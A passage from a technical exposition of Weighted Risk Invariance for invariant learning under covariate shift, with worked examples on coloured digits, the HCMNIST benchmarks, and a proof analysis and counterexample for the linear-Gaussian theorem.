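- *Density-ratio weights* are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = p_i/p_j$, or $\alpha = p_j/p_i$ and $\beta = 1$.

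The idea of weighting both sides comes from Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They studied ordinary covariate shift between training and test data. The usual remedy gives each training example the weight $p_{\text{te}}(x)/p_{\text{tr}}(x)$, the ratio of its test density to its training density, and another family of methods weights the test examples by the inverse ratio. Either ratio can be very large for some inputs, and then a few examples dominate the calculation. Weighting both sides avoids this. For any cap $C > 0$, they propose

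$$\alpha(x) = \min\left(C\,\frac{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}{p_{\text{te}}(x)},\, 1\right), \qquad \beta(x) = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{te}}(x)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x)},\, C\right),$$

where $\alpha$ applies to test examples and $\beta$ to training examples. These weights satisfy $\alpha p_{\text{te}} = \beta p_{\text{tr}}$ and never exceed 1 and $C$ respectively.

Wong and colleagues applied the identity to pairs of training environments and to the invariant features alone. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weighted Risk Invariance for Density-Aware Domain Generalization*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues had argued that research on invariant learning paid too little attention to shifts in the invariant features.

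For the zeros and sevens, the density weights in environment 1 are 0.2 for a zero and 0.8 for a seven. In environment 2 they are 0.8 and 0.2. The invariant predictor's weighted risks are

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.048$$

in environment 1 and

$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.048$$

in environment 2. In both environments the total weight is 0.16 on zeros and 0.16 on sevens, or 0.32 altogether. The colour predictor is equally accurate on both digits, so its weighted risks are $0.32 \times 0.10 = 0.032$ and $0.32 \times 0.20 = 0.064$. The invariant predictor now has equal risks and the colour predictor does not.

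With density-ratio weights, environment 1 keeps its risk of 0.09. In environment 2, a zero gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and a seven gets $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so the invariant predictor's weighted risk there is

$$0.2 \times 4 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.09.$$

The table gives the weighted risks in environments 1 and 2 for each scheme, including the capped weights with $C = 1$.

| Weights | Digit | Colour | Digit for zeros, colour for sevens |
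|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.06 and 0.17 |
| Density | 0.048 and 0.048 | 0.032 and 0.064 | 0.024 and 0.040 |
| Density ratio | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.06 and 0.08 |
| Capped, $C = 1$ | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.04 and 0.08 | 0.03 and 0.05 |

All three schemes lead to the same conclusion, but the gaps differ in size, and the size matters when the gap is used as a penalty. WRI's penalty is the squared difference between weighted risks, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. The mixed rule's total training error is 0.23, against 0.30 for the digit predictor, and its squared gap under density weights is 0.000256. If we count the pair of environments once, the digit predictor has the lower objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 270.

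The schemes also differ when an input occurs in only one environment. If environment 2 had no zeros, the ratio $p_1/p_2$ would be undefined for them. Density weights would give every zero a weight of 0 in environment 1, so the penalty would compare the environments only on sevens. That comparison is valid, but a predictor could use colour on the zeros without affecting its penalty. Wong and colleagues note that the ordinary training loss determines the predictor's behaviour in such regions, and they regard overlap between environments as a basic requirement of invariant learning. They also prefer density weights because they tend to vary less than ratios.

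### Why every spurious-free predictor passes

The invariant predictor's equal scores in the example are an instance of Proposition 1 of Wong and colleagues: if a predictor is spurious-free and the weights satisfy the matching condition, its weighted risks are equal for every pair of environments. The proof starts from the weighted risk in environment $i$ written out in full:

$$\iiint \alpha(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{spu}}), y)\; p_i(x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{spu}}, y)\; dx_{\text{spu}}\, dx_{\text{inv}}\, dy.$$

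Since $f$ is spurious-free, $f(x_{\text{inv}})$ can replace $f(x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{spu}})$. Now neither the loss nor the weight involves $x_{\text{spu}}$, so both can move outside the inner integral:

$$\iint \alpha(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(x_{\text{inv}}), y) \left[\int p_i(x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{spu}}, y)\, dx_{\text{spu}}\right] dx_{\text{inv}}\, dy.$$

The bracket is the joint density of the invariant features and the label, $p_i(x_{\text{inv}}, y)$, which equals $p(y \mid x_{\text{inv}})\,p_i(x_{\text{inv}})$. Let

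$$L_f(x_{\text{inv}}) = \int \ell(f(x_{\text{inv}}), y)\; p(y \mid x_{\text{inv}})\, dy$$

be the predictor's expected loss at one value of the invariant features. This is the same in every environment because $p(y \mid x_{\text{inv}})$ is. The weighted risk is then

$$\int L_f(x_{\text{inv}})\;\alpha(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_i(x_{\text{inv}})\; dx_{\text{inv}}.$$

The same steps for environment $j$ give the integral of $L_f(x_{\text{inv}})\,\beta(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_j(x_{\text{inv}})$. The matching condition $\alpha p_i = \beta p_j$ makes the two integrals equal, which completes the proof.

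In the example, $L_f$ for the digit predictor is 0.05 at a zero and 0.25 at a seven. These values can differ by any amount, because the weights make each value count equally on both sides.

The argument does not need the full factorisation that Wong and colleagues assume. It does not use the assumption that the spurious features depend only on the label, so the result would still hold if sevens tended to be green regardless of their label. The result also holds for any loss for which the integrals exist.

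However, $p(y \mid x_{\text{inv}})$ must still be fixed across environments, so noise can differ between inputs but not between environments. If careless labelling in environment 2 added 10 points to the error rate on both digits, the invariant predictor's density-weighted risks would be 0.048 and 0.080. No other positive weights would equalise them, because the predictor's expected loss would be higher in environment 2 at every value of the invariant features.

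A network that ignores colour but has not yet learned to recognise sevens also has equal weighted risks, so the penalty does not push it to learn them. V-REx would respond to the network's higher unweighted risk in environment 2, where sevens are common. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al.) counts this response as an advantage of V-REx, because it can make a model of limited capacity attend to rare inputs. Weighted risk invariance lacks this advantage, as does IRM, which does not respond to covariate shift. Krueger and colleagues expected IRM to work better than V-REx when some examples or environments are inherently noisier.

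### Why matching the whole input does not work

The step that moves the weight outside the inner integral is valid only if the weight does not depend on $x_{\text{spu}}$. Otherwise the weight stays inside, and the integral becomes

$$p_i(x_{\text{inv}}, y) \int \alpha(x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{spu}})\; p_i(x_{\text{spu}} \mid x_{\text{inv}}, y)\; dx_{\text{spu}}.$$

The new factor is the average weight of the examples with a given label and given invariant features. Spurious features occur more often with some labels than with others, so this average usually depends on $y$. The weights then distort the label's distribution given the invariant features. Weighting by clinic appointments would distort the label's distribution among smokers in the same way.

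Wong and colleagues say that simple examples show this, and the zeros and sevens are one. Suppose we give environment 2 density-ratio weights for the pair of digit and colour, so that its whole input distribution matches that of environment 1. In environment 1, 86% of the zeros are in the colour of label 0, compared with 77% in environment 2. Zeros in that colour therefore get a weight of 4.47, and zeros in the other colour get 2.43. Most zeros with label 1 are in the other colour, so the weighting reduces their share of the zeros. The label noise then appears to be 3.6% instead of 5% on zeros, and 22.5% instead of 25% on sevens.

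The invariant predictor's weighted risk is now 0.073 in environment 2, compared with 0.09 in environment 1, so it fails the test even though it ignores colour. The colour predictor's risks are 0.10 and 0.138, a larger gap, so comparing gaps still ranks the two predictors correctly in this case. But a gap no longer proves that a predictor uses spurious features.

In practice, computing the weights requires the invariant features that the method is supposed to find. The digit experiment below avoids this problem by supplying the features directly.

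### The same effect with ten digits

Wong and colleagues built two variants of Colored MNIST to test V-REx and WRI under unequal noise. The first, HCMNIST, is *heteroskedastic* (hence the H), meaning that the label is harder to predict for some inputs than for others. It flips the labels of the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 with probability 5%, and those of the other six digits with probability 25%. Colour works as in the original dataset.

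The second variant, HCMNIST-CS, adds invariant covariate shift. Wong and colleagues put 65% of the images of 0, 1, 5 and 6 in the first training environment, 5% in the second and 30% in the test environment. They distribute the other digits so that all three environments have the same number of images.

These four easy digits make up about 40% of MNIST, so they account for roughly 78% of the first environment and 6% of the second. A rule that classifies every shape perfectly is wrong about 9% of the time in the first environment and 24% in the second, a gap of about 14 points. A rule that uses only colour is wrong 20% of the time in the first and 10% in the second, a gap of 10 points. The proportions are close to those of the zeros and sevens, except that colour is now less reliable in the easier environment.

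For an idealised comparison, Wong and colleagues replaced each image with two numbers, one for the digit and one for the colour. They then calculated the two penalties for the best predictor that uses only the digit and the best that uses only the colour, without training a network. The results, in units of 0.001, were:

| Penalty | Dataset | Digit predictor | Colour predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
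| V-REx | HCMNIST | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| V-REx | HCMNIST-CS | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| WRI | HCMNIST | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| WRI | HCMNIST-CS | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Without the shift, both penalties are zero for the digit predictor and positive for the colour predictor. With the shift, the digit predictor's WRI penalty is still zero, but its V-REx penalty is almost three times as high as the colour predictor's. Wong and colleagues also tried a predictor that used both features, and V-REx penalised it less than the digit predictor, as it does the mixed rule for zeros and sevens. On the image versions, V-REx also loses accuracy under the shift.

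The zeros for the digit predictor follow from Proposition 1 and the gap formula. The colour predictor's V-REx penalty is harder to explain. It falls from 5.4 to 0.4 when digits are moved between environments, but the move should hardly change that predictor's risks, because colour disagrees with the label as often as before and the two classes stay roughly balanced. Wong and colleagues do not explain the fall or state which loss they used. The digit predictor's positive penalty shows that V-REx can penalize an invariant predictor, but how strongly V-REx favours the colour predictor over it is less certain.

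The fall in the WRI penalty for colour, from 4.7 to 0.8, is closer to the expected size. Density weights are small where the environments overlap little. With the proportions above, the total weight falls from about 0.10 to 0.046 when the digits move. A squared gap should therefore shrink to about a fifth of its size, which would take the penalty from 4.7 to about 1.

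## Equal weighted risk in the linear-Gaussian model

For linear regression with Gaussian noise, Theorem 1 of Wong and colleagues states the converse of Proposition 1, that a predictor with equal weighted risks across environments must be spurious-free. The algebra is valid for density-ratio weights, but only with more environments than the theorem requires. The conclusion can fail with density weights, which WRI uses.

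In the model, the distribution of the invariant features may differ between environments. The label and the spurious features in environment $i$ are

$$Y = w^* \cdot X_{\text{inv}} + \varepsilon, \qquad X_{\text{spu}} = \mu_i Y + \eta_i,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta_i$ are Gaussian with mean zero and independent of each other and of $X_{\text{inv}}$. The coefficients $w^*$ and the variance of $\varepsilon$ are the same everywhere. The vector $\mu_i$ gives the strength and sign of each spurious feature's link to the label in environment $i$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ of $\eta_i$ describes the noise in those features.

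The predictor is $f(x) = w_{\text{inv}} \cdot x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}} \cdot x_{\text{spu}}$, and risk is measured with squared loss. Let $d_{\text{spu}}$ be the number of spurious features. By the theorem, if there are more than $d_{\text{spu}}$ environments in general position and the predictor has equal weighted risks for every pair of them, then $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$. The theorem also shows that with density-ratio weights, environments are in general position with probability 1.

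### One equation for each pair

Suppose the weights for two environments $i$ and $j$ satisfy the matching condition. Then $X_{\text{inv}}$ has the same weighted distribution in both. The label depends on $X_{\text{inv}}$ in the same way in both, so the weighted expectations of $X_{\text{inv}}Y$ and $Y^2$ are also the same. Call these $v$ and $c$, and let $m$ be the total weight.

The weighted risk in environment $i$ is the weighted expectation of $(w_{\text{inv}} \cdot X_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}} \cdot X_{\text{spu}} - Y)^2$. Expanding the square and substituting $\mu_i Y + \eta_i$ for $X_{\text{spu}}$ gives

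$$K + w_{\text{spu}}^\top\left(c\,\mu_i\mu_i^\top + m\Sigma_i\right)w_{\text{spu}} + 2\,(w_{\text{inv}} \cdot v - c)\;\mu_i \cdot w_{\text{spu}}.$$

The constant $K$ collects the terms without $w_{\text{spu}}$. It is the same in both environments, so it cancels when we set the two risks equal. What remains is

$$w_{\text{spu}}^\top A_{ij}\, w_{\text{spu}} + \gamma\, u_{ij} \cdot w_{\text{spu}} = 0,$$

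with

$$A_{ij} = c\,(\mu_i\mu_i^\top - \mu_j\mu_j^\top) + m\,(\Sigma_i - \Sigma_j), \qquad u_{ij} = 2c\,(\mu_i - \mu_j), \qquad \gamma = \frac{w_{\text{inv}} \cdot v}{c} - 1.$$

Wong and colleagues write $\gamma$ as $2\,w_{\text{inv}} \cdot v - 1$, which appears to be an error because the expansion gives the formula above. The invariant coefficients $w_{\text{inv}}$ now appear only in the scalar $\gamma$.

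Setting $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$ always solves the equation, as Proposition 1 requires. Any other solution is a predictor that uses spurious features and still has equal weighted risks across this pair of environments.

### General position

The proof rules out the other solutions by factoring the equation:

$$\left(A_{ij}\, w_{\text{spu}} + \gamma\, u_{ij}\right) \cdot w_{\text{spu}} = 0.$$

Thus $w_{\text{spu}}$ must be perpendicular to the bracketed vector for every pair. If these vectors span the whole $d_{\text{spu}}$-dimensional space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$.

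Under Definition A.1 of Wong and colleagues, a set of environments is in *general position* if there are more than $2d_{\text{spu}}$ pairs and, for every number $\gamma$ and every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $A_{ij}x + \gamma u_{ij}$ over all pairs span $d_{\text{spu}}$ dimensions. A non-zero $w_{\text{spu}}$ would then have to be perpendicular to every vector in the space, including itself, which is impossible.

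Zero weights fail this condition because they make every $A_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$ zero. Duplicate environments also fail it, so the condition essentially requires the environments to vary. Arjovsky and colleagues used a similar condition in their analysis of IRM, and they describe each new environment in general position as removing one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. They note that two random halves of one dataset provide no variety, while splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can provide variety but destroy the invariance. They tried but failed to extend the condition to nonlinear models.

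General position is a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. It fails if any non-zero vector is perpendicular to all the bracketed vectors, whereas a predictor that uses spurious features has equal weighted risk across environments only if $w_{\text{spu}}$ is perpendicular to all of them. This difference affects how many environments each condition requires.

### Two environments and one spurious feature

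The smallest case that meets the theorem's stated requirement on the number of environments has one spurious feature and two environments. Suppose there is also one invariant feature, with $w^* = 1$, and all noise variances are 1. Let $\mu$ be 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The invariant feature is standard normal in the first environment, and density-ratio weights give it the same distribution in the second.

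Write the predictor as $a\,x_{\text{inv}} + b\,x_{\text{spu}}$. Its error is $(1 - a - b\mu)X_{\text{inv}} + (1 - b\mu)\varepsilon - b\eta$, so its weighted risk is

$$R(\mu) = (1 - a - b\mu)^2 + (1 - b\mu)^2 + b^2.$$

Subtracting the risk in one environment from the risk in another gives

$$R(\mu_i) - R(\mu_j) = 2b\,(\mu_i - \mu_j)\left[b\,(\mu_i + \mu_j) - (2 - a)\right].$$

The risks are therefore equal if $b = 0$ or if the square bracket is zero. With $\mu = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the bracket is zero whenever $a = 2 - 3b$. Along that line, the risk in both environments is $6b^2 - 6b + 2$, which is lowest at $b = 0.5$. The predictor there is $0.5x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5x_{\text{spu}}$, and its risk is 0.5, compared with 1 for the invariant predictor. Choosing the lowest risk among predictors with equal risks therefore selects one that uses the spurious feature.

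The table compares the two with the predictor that has the lowest average risk in the two training environments. The last two columns are for new environments, again weighted so that $X_{\text{inv}}$ is standard normal.

| Predictor | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 2$ | $\mu = 3$ | $\mu = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk: $0.4x_{\text{inv}} + 0.4x_{\text{spu}}$ | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 3.12 |
| Lowest equal risk: $0.5x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5x_{\text{spu}}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
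| Invariant: $x_{\text{inv}}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this case, the predictor constrained to have equal weighted risk puts more weight on the spurious feature than the unconstrained predictor does, and it has a higher risk in both new environments.

Two environments aren't always too few, though. For general values $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the lowest risk among passing predictors with $b \neq 0$ approaches or equals

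$$2 - \frac{(\mu_1 + \mu_2)^2}{1 + \mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2}.$$

This is below the invariant predictor's risk of 1 exactly when $\mu_1\mu_2 > 1/2$. If the spurious relation has opposite signs in the two environments, the other predictors still pass, but all of them have a risk above 1, so choosing the lowest equal risk gives the invariant predictor. With $\mu = 1$ and $\mu = -1$, for example, the other predictors' risks are above 2. Similarly, $2S + C$ passed on the coloured digits but predicted badly. The dangerous case is two environments in which the spurious feature is strong and has the same sign. This case is probably common, since people would be less likely to suspect or use a feature that was useful in only one environment.

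### A third environment

Adding the environment with $\mu = 3$ to the training data exposes the predictor $0.5x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5x_{\text{spu}}$, whose risk there is 1.5. It also exposes every other predictor that uses the spurious feature. As a function of $\mu$, the risk is

$$R(\mu) = 2b^2\mu^2 - 2b\,(2-a)\,\mu + \text{constant},$$

and a quadratic with the same value at three different points must be constant, so $b = 0$. Krueger and colleagues used the same fact for three interventions on one input. Here the three environments differ in how the spurious feature responds to the label, and nobody has to fix a variable at a chosen value.

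The argument relies on the spurious feature having the same noise in every environment. Suppose its noise variance is 3 in the middle environment and still 1 in the other two. The predictor $0.5x_{\text{spu}}$, which ignores the invariant feature altogether, then has these risks:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mu = 1&: \quad 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.75,\\
\mu = 2&: \quad 0^2 + 0^2 + 0.25 \times 3 = 0.75,\\
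\mu = 3&: \quad 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.75.
\end{aligned}$$

All three are equal and below 1. General position excludes this kind of coincidence. Any middle variance other than 3 would break the equality, so the coincidence has probability zero if the variances come from a continuous distribution.

Knowing that the exceptions have probability zero is less reassuring for a penalty than for an exact constraint. If the middle variance is 2.9, the three environments are in general position and the theorem's conclusion holds, but the risk of $0.5x_{\text{spu}}$ in the middle environment falls only to 0.725. Suppose that $X_{\text{inv}}$ is standard normal in all three environments, so that every weight can be set to 1. The total training risk is then 2.225 for $0.5x_{\text{spu}}$ and 3 for the invariant predictor. For $0.5x_{\text{spu}}$, the squared differences between the environments'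 risks sum to 0.00125, counting each pair once. The invariant predictor therefore has the lower objective only if the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ exceeds 620.

A penalty with a finite coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't remove the spurious feature completely, even when all noise variances equal 1. Giving the spurious feature a small positive coefficient $b$ in the invariant predictor lowers the total training risk by about $12b$ and adds about $24\lambda b^2$ to the penalty. The best $b$ is therefore roughly $1/(4\lambda)$ for large $\lambda$, or about 0.0025 when $\lambda = 100$. A coefficient this small does little harm unless $\mu$ becomes very large in a new environment.

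### How many environments the theorem needs

Theorem 1 requires more environments than spurious features, and Definition A.1 requires more than $2d_{\text{spu}}$ pairs of environments. Neither requirement implies the other. With one spurious feature, two environments are enough for the theorem, but they form only one pair, which is too few for the definition. With ten spurious features, seven environments form 21 pairs, which is enough for the definition, but the theorem requires at least 11 environments.

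Under density-ratio weights with one reference environment, counting pairs of environments overstates the number of independent equations. These weights give every environment the reference's distribution of $X_{\text{inv}}$. If environments 2 and 3 each have the same weighted risk as environment 1, they have the same weighted risk as each other. So $k$ environments give $k - 1$ independent equations, and seven environments give six vectors, which cannot span ten dimensions.

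There must be more environments than spurious features because otherwise, if the noise is the same in every environment, some combination of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in all of them. Suppose there are two spurious features and two environments, with $\mu = (1, 2)$ in one, $\mu = (2, 1)$ in the other, and the same noise in both. The sum of the two features equals three times the label plus the same amount of noise in both environments. Comparing risks between these environments therefore cannot rule out a predictor that uses the sum, even though each feature's own relation to the label changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive the same threshold for IRM in a related linear model.

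Equal weighted risk alone does not force $w_{\text{spu}}$ to zero, even with one more environment than there are spurious features. With density-ratio weights and one reference, $d_{\text{spu}} + 1$ environments give $d_{\text{spu}}$ quadratic equations in $w_{\text{spu}}$ and $\gamma$. Any multiple of a solution $(w_{\text{spu}}, \gamma)$ is also a solution. Bézout's theorem, which counts the common solutions of polynomial equations, then gives $2^{d_{\text{spu}}} - 1$ solutions with non-zero $w_{\text{spu}}$, except for special choices of the environments. This count treats multiples as one solution and includes complex solutions. Non-real solutions come in pairs and the total is odd, so at least one solution is real. Some choice of $w_{\text{inv}}$ produces the required $\gamma$, and the resulting predictor has equal weighted risk across the environments while using spurious features.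 Its risk need not be low, as the example with $\mu = 1$ and $\mu = -1$ shows.

One more environment usually removes these solutions, because it adds an equation that they satisfy only by coincidence. With density-ratio weights, the conclusion of the theorem therefore holds for almost all sets of at least $d_{\text{spu}} + 2$ environments.

The proof by general position needs more environments than Theorem 1 states. To support the claim that general position has probability 1, Wong and colleagues cite two earlier results without checking their counts against the theorem. Lemma S4 of *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes more than $2d_{\text{spu}}$ environments. Theorem 10 of Arjovsky and colleagues shows that vectors in $d$ dimensions almost always span more than $d - r$ dimensions if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them.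 Spanning the whole space means $r = 1$, which requires at least $2d$ vectors. Here the vectors have $d_{\text{spu}}$ dimensions and each compares an environment with the reference, so Theorem 10 requires at least $2d_{\text{spu}} + 1$ environments, the same count as Lemma S4.

The smallest number of environments that meets each count is:

| Spurious features | Theorem 1 as stated | Pair count in Definition A.1 | Enough for almost all environments (ratio weights) | Cited results |
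|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 | 12 | 21 |

Theorem 1 assumes general position, which fails when there are too few environments. The theorem is then still true but does not apply. The claim that general position holds with probability 1 requires a larger number of environments.

The pair count grows more slowly, but the requirements in the other three columns grow linearly with the number of spurious features. An image model may have hundreds of these features, and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct sources. Arjovsky and colleagues call their linear bound pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. One possible reason, based on the calculation with $\mu_1\mu_2$, is that the other solutions may exist but predict too badly for training to arrive at them.

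### Density weights

The proof assumes that $\gamma$ is the same for every pair of environments. Its value depends on $v$ and $c$, which are expectations under the weighted distribution of the invariant features. With density-ratio weights and a single reference, that distribution is the same for every pair, so $\gamma$ is too. With density weights, the distribution for the pair $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $p_i(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_j(x_{\text{inv}})$, which generally changes from pair to pair. The same $w_{\text{inv}}$ then produces a different $\gamma$ in each equation, and Definition A.1 does not cover that case.

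This gap in the proof is enough to make the conclusion fail. Take three invariant features with $w^* = (1, 1, 1)$, one spurious feature, and all noise variances equal to 1. In each of three environments, the invariant features are independent normal variables with mean zero. Their variances are:

| Environment | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 4 |
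| 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The product of two normal densities with mean zero is, up to a constant, another normal density with mean zero, whose inverse variance is the sum of the two inverse variances. After density weighting, the variances are therefore $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for environments 1 and 2, $(\tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12)$ for environments 1 and 3, and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$ for environments 2 and 3.

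Now consider the predictor with $w_{\text{inv}} = (1.05, 0.75, 0.45)$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0.1$. For environments 1 and 2, its weighted risks divided by the total weight are

$$0.45^2 \times 1 + 0.15^2 \times \tfrac12 + 0.15^2 \times \tfrac12 + 0.6^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.595$$

in environment 1 and

$$0.55^2 \times 1 + 0.25^2 \times \tfrac12 + 0.05^2 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.595$$

in environment 2. In each line, the first three terms come from the invariant features, the fourth from the noise in the label and the last from the noise in the spurious feature. The same calculation gives 0.505 on both sides for environments 1 and 3, and 0.445 on both sides for environments 2 and 3. The predictor uses the spurious feature and passes every comparison.

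These environments satisfy Definition A.1. There are three pairs, more than twice the number of spurious features. With only one spurious dimension, the vectors fail to span the space only if all three are zero. That would require $9x$, $10x$ and $11x$ to be equal, which is impossible for non-zero $x$. All the stated conditions of Theorem 1 hold, so this is a counterexample to the theorem for density weights.

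The solution also doesn't depend on the exact numbers chosen. For any fixed value of $w_{\text{spu}}$, the three equations are linear in the three invariant coefficients, and they still have a solution if the variances or the values of $\mu$ change slightly. The invariant coefficients can be chosen to give each pair the $\gamma$ that makes the weighted risks equal despite the spurious feature. With a fourth environment, there would be six equations but only four coefficients, so a solution would exist only by coincidence. Unlike with ratio weights, the number of environments needed depends on the number of invariant features as well as spurious ones.

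The training loss is lower for the predictor that uses the spurious feature than for the invariant predictor. Its unweighted risks in the three environments are about 0.84, 0.91 and 0.70, and the invariant predictor's are all 1. The WRI penalty is zero for both, so the WRI objective is also lower for the predictor that uses the spurious feature, however large $\lambda$ is. If the spurious relation reversed to $\mu = -4$, with the invariant features distributed as in environment 1, that predictor's risk would rise to about 3.66.

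Wong and colleagues claim that general position holds with probability 1 for density-ratio weights, and only conjecture this for other weights. Proving the conjecture as stated would not be enough, because the environments in the counterexample are in general position and the conclusion still fails. A stronger definition of general position could allow a different $\gamma$ for each pair, but three environments with three invariant features would then fail to satisfy it for a range of parameter values.

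Density-ratio weights rule out the predictor because its weighted risks are unequal: 0.84, 0.99 and 1.26 with environment 1 as the reference. However, these risks would be hard to estimate from data. Whichever environment is the reference, each of the others has one feature with a third of the reference's variance, so the weights grow so quickly away from the centre that the estimated risk has infinite variance. In this example, a learner with a finite sample would therefore need other weights, which would not support the theorem.

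### What equal weighted risk leaves undecided

Even when the theorem applies, it fixes only $w_{\text{spu}}$. The invariant coefficients can take any value, so minimising the training risk has to choose them. With $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$, the unweighted risk in environment $i$ is

$$(w^* - w_{\text{inv}})^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{p_i}\left[X_{\text{inv}}X_{\text{inv}}^\top\right](w^* - w_{\text{inv}}) + \sigma_y^2,$$

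where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$. Setting $w_{\text{inv}} = w^*$ minimises it in every environment at once, so the two parts of the objective don't conflict once the spurious feature is gone. Wald and colleagues study a stricter condition, calibration in every environment, which fixes $w_{\text{inv}}$ as well.

The formula also shows that the model is homoskedastic. The invariant predictor's risk is $\sigma_y^2$ in every environment, with or without weights, so comparing unweighted risks would not penalise it. The weights matter here only for imperfect predictors, such as $0.5x_{\text{inv}}$. The theorem therefore does not cover the zeros and sevens, where the weights were necessary even for the invariant predictor.

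The same algebra holds even if the noise in the label depends on $X_{\text{inv}}$ and the expected label is not linear in $X_{\text{inv}}$. The label enters the algebra only through the weighted expectations $v$ and $c$, which are the same in both environments of a pair whenever the label has a fixed distribution given the invariant features. The predictor must still be linear, and the spurious features must still be a linear function of the label plus independent noise.

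For instance, suppose the label noise in the example with one invariant feature has variance $x_{\text{inv}}^2$ instead of 1. If $X_{\text{inv}}$ has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, the invariant predictor's unweighted risks are 1 and 4. Density-ratio weights with the first environment as the reference make both risks equal to 1. The average noise variance after weighting is 1, as before, so the formula for $R(\mu)$ does not change. Two environments with $\mu = 1$ and $\mu = 2$ still select $0.5x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5x_{\text{spu}}$, and a third with $\mu = 3$ still rules it out.

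## Degenerate solutions: predictors and weights that pass without being useful

Weighted risks can be equal for reasons unrelated to whether the predictor ignores spurious features. The weights may be zero, the environments may have no inputs in common, or the predictor may be constant. Errors in one part of the data can also cancel errors in another, and a model that fits its training data perfectly has zero training loss in every environment.

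### Zero weights

Zero weights satisfy the matching condition $\alpha p_i = \beta p_j$ and give every predictor equal weighted risks. The WRI penalty is then zero, so training reduces to ERM.

Wong and colleagues exclude zero weights by assuming general position. Density-ratio weights can't all be zero even without this assumption, because the reference environment's weights are all 1. For other weights, their conjecture that general position holds with probability 1 needs to be restricted to some class of weights, since zero weights are a counterexample.

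Very small weights cause nearly the same problem, and general position does not exclude them. Multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies every gap between weighted risks by $c$ and the penalty by $c^2$. For the zeros and sevens, the digit predictor had a lower objective than the mixed rule only when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ exceeded about 270. With weights ten times smaller, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 27,000. Dividing each weighted risk by the total weight would remove this dependence on scale.

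The scale of the weights matters most when a model learns them together with the predictor, because the model can then lower the penalty by shrinking the weights. For this reason, WRI includes a term that discourages small density estimates.

### Environments with no inputs in common

Density weights are automatically zero if the invariant features never take the same value in both environments. Suppose environment 1 contains only images of the digit 0 and environment 2 only images of the digit 7, with the same label noise and colouring as before. Every image then gets a weight of zero, so the penalty is zero for every predictor and every $\lambda$.

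ERM selects the mixed rule. This rule has error rates of 5% and 20% here, but it is wrong almost half the time in the earlier example's new environment, where the colours reverse.

Different weights would not help, because the matching condition forces $\alpha$ to be zero where $p_i$ is positive and $p_j$ is zero. Every valid choice of weights therefore discards all the data. No other method could identify colour as spurious from these data without further assumptions. Each digit appears in only one environment, so the data are consistent with the label having a fixed distribution given the digit and colour together. If it did, colour would be an invariant feature, and a predictor ought to use it.

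The penalty can lose its effect well before the overlap disappears. Suppose the only invariant feature is normal with variance 1 in both environments, and its means are a distance $D$ apart. The total density weight is

$$\int p_1(x)\,p_2(x)\,dx = \frac{e^{-D^2/4}}{2\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

Increasing the distance $D$ between the means from 0 to 6 divides this total by about 8,100, so the same average difference in loss contributes about 66 million times less to the penalty. With density-ratio weights the total doesn't change, but at $D = 6$ their mean square is $e^{36}$, so a few extremely rare examples have most of the weight and no realistic sample would give a usable estimate.

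Wong and colleagues support their view that invariant learning requires overlap by citing a theorem from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021). But that theorem is about overlap between new environments and all the training environments combined, not overlap among the training environments themselves.

The theorem is about linear classification, where a linear rule on the invariant features determines the label, which is then flipped with a fixed probability $q$ below one half. The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features. During training, the invariant features are bounded and leave a gap on either side of the true boundary. If the invariant features can take any values in new environments, then every deterministic algorithm has an error rate above $q in some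 allowed environment. Ahuja and colleagues avoid this by requiring every value of the invariant features in a new environment to lie within the range covered by at least one training environment.

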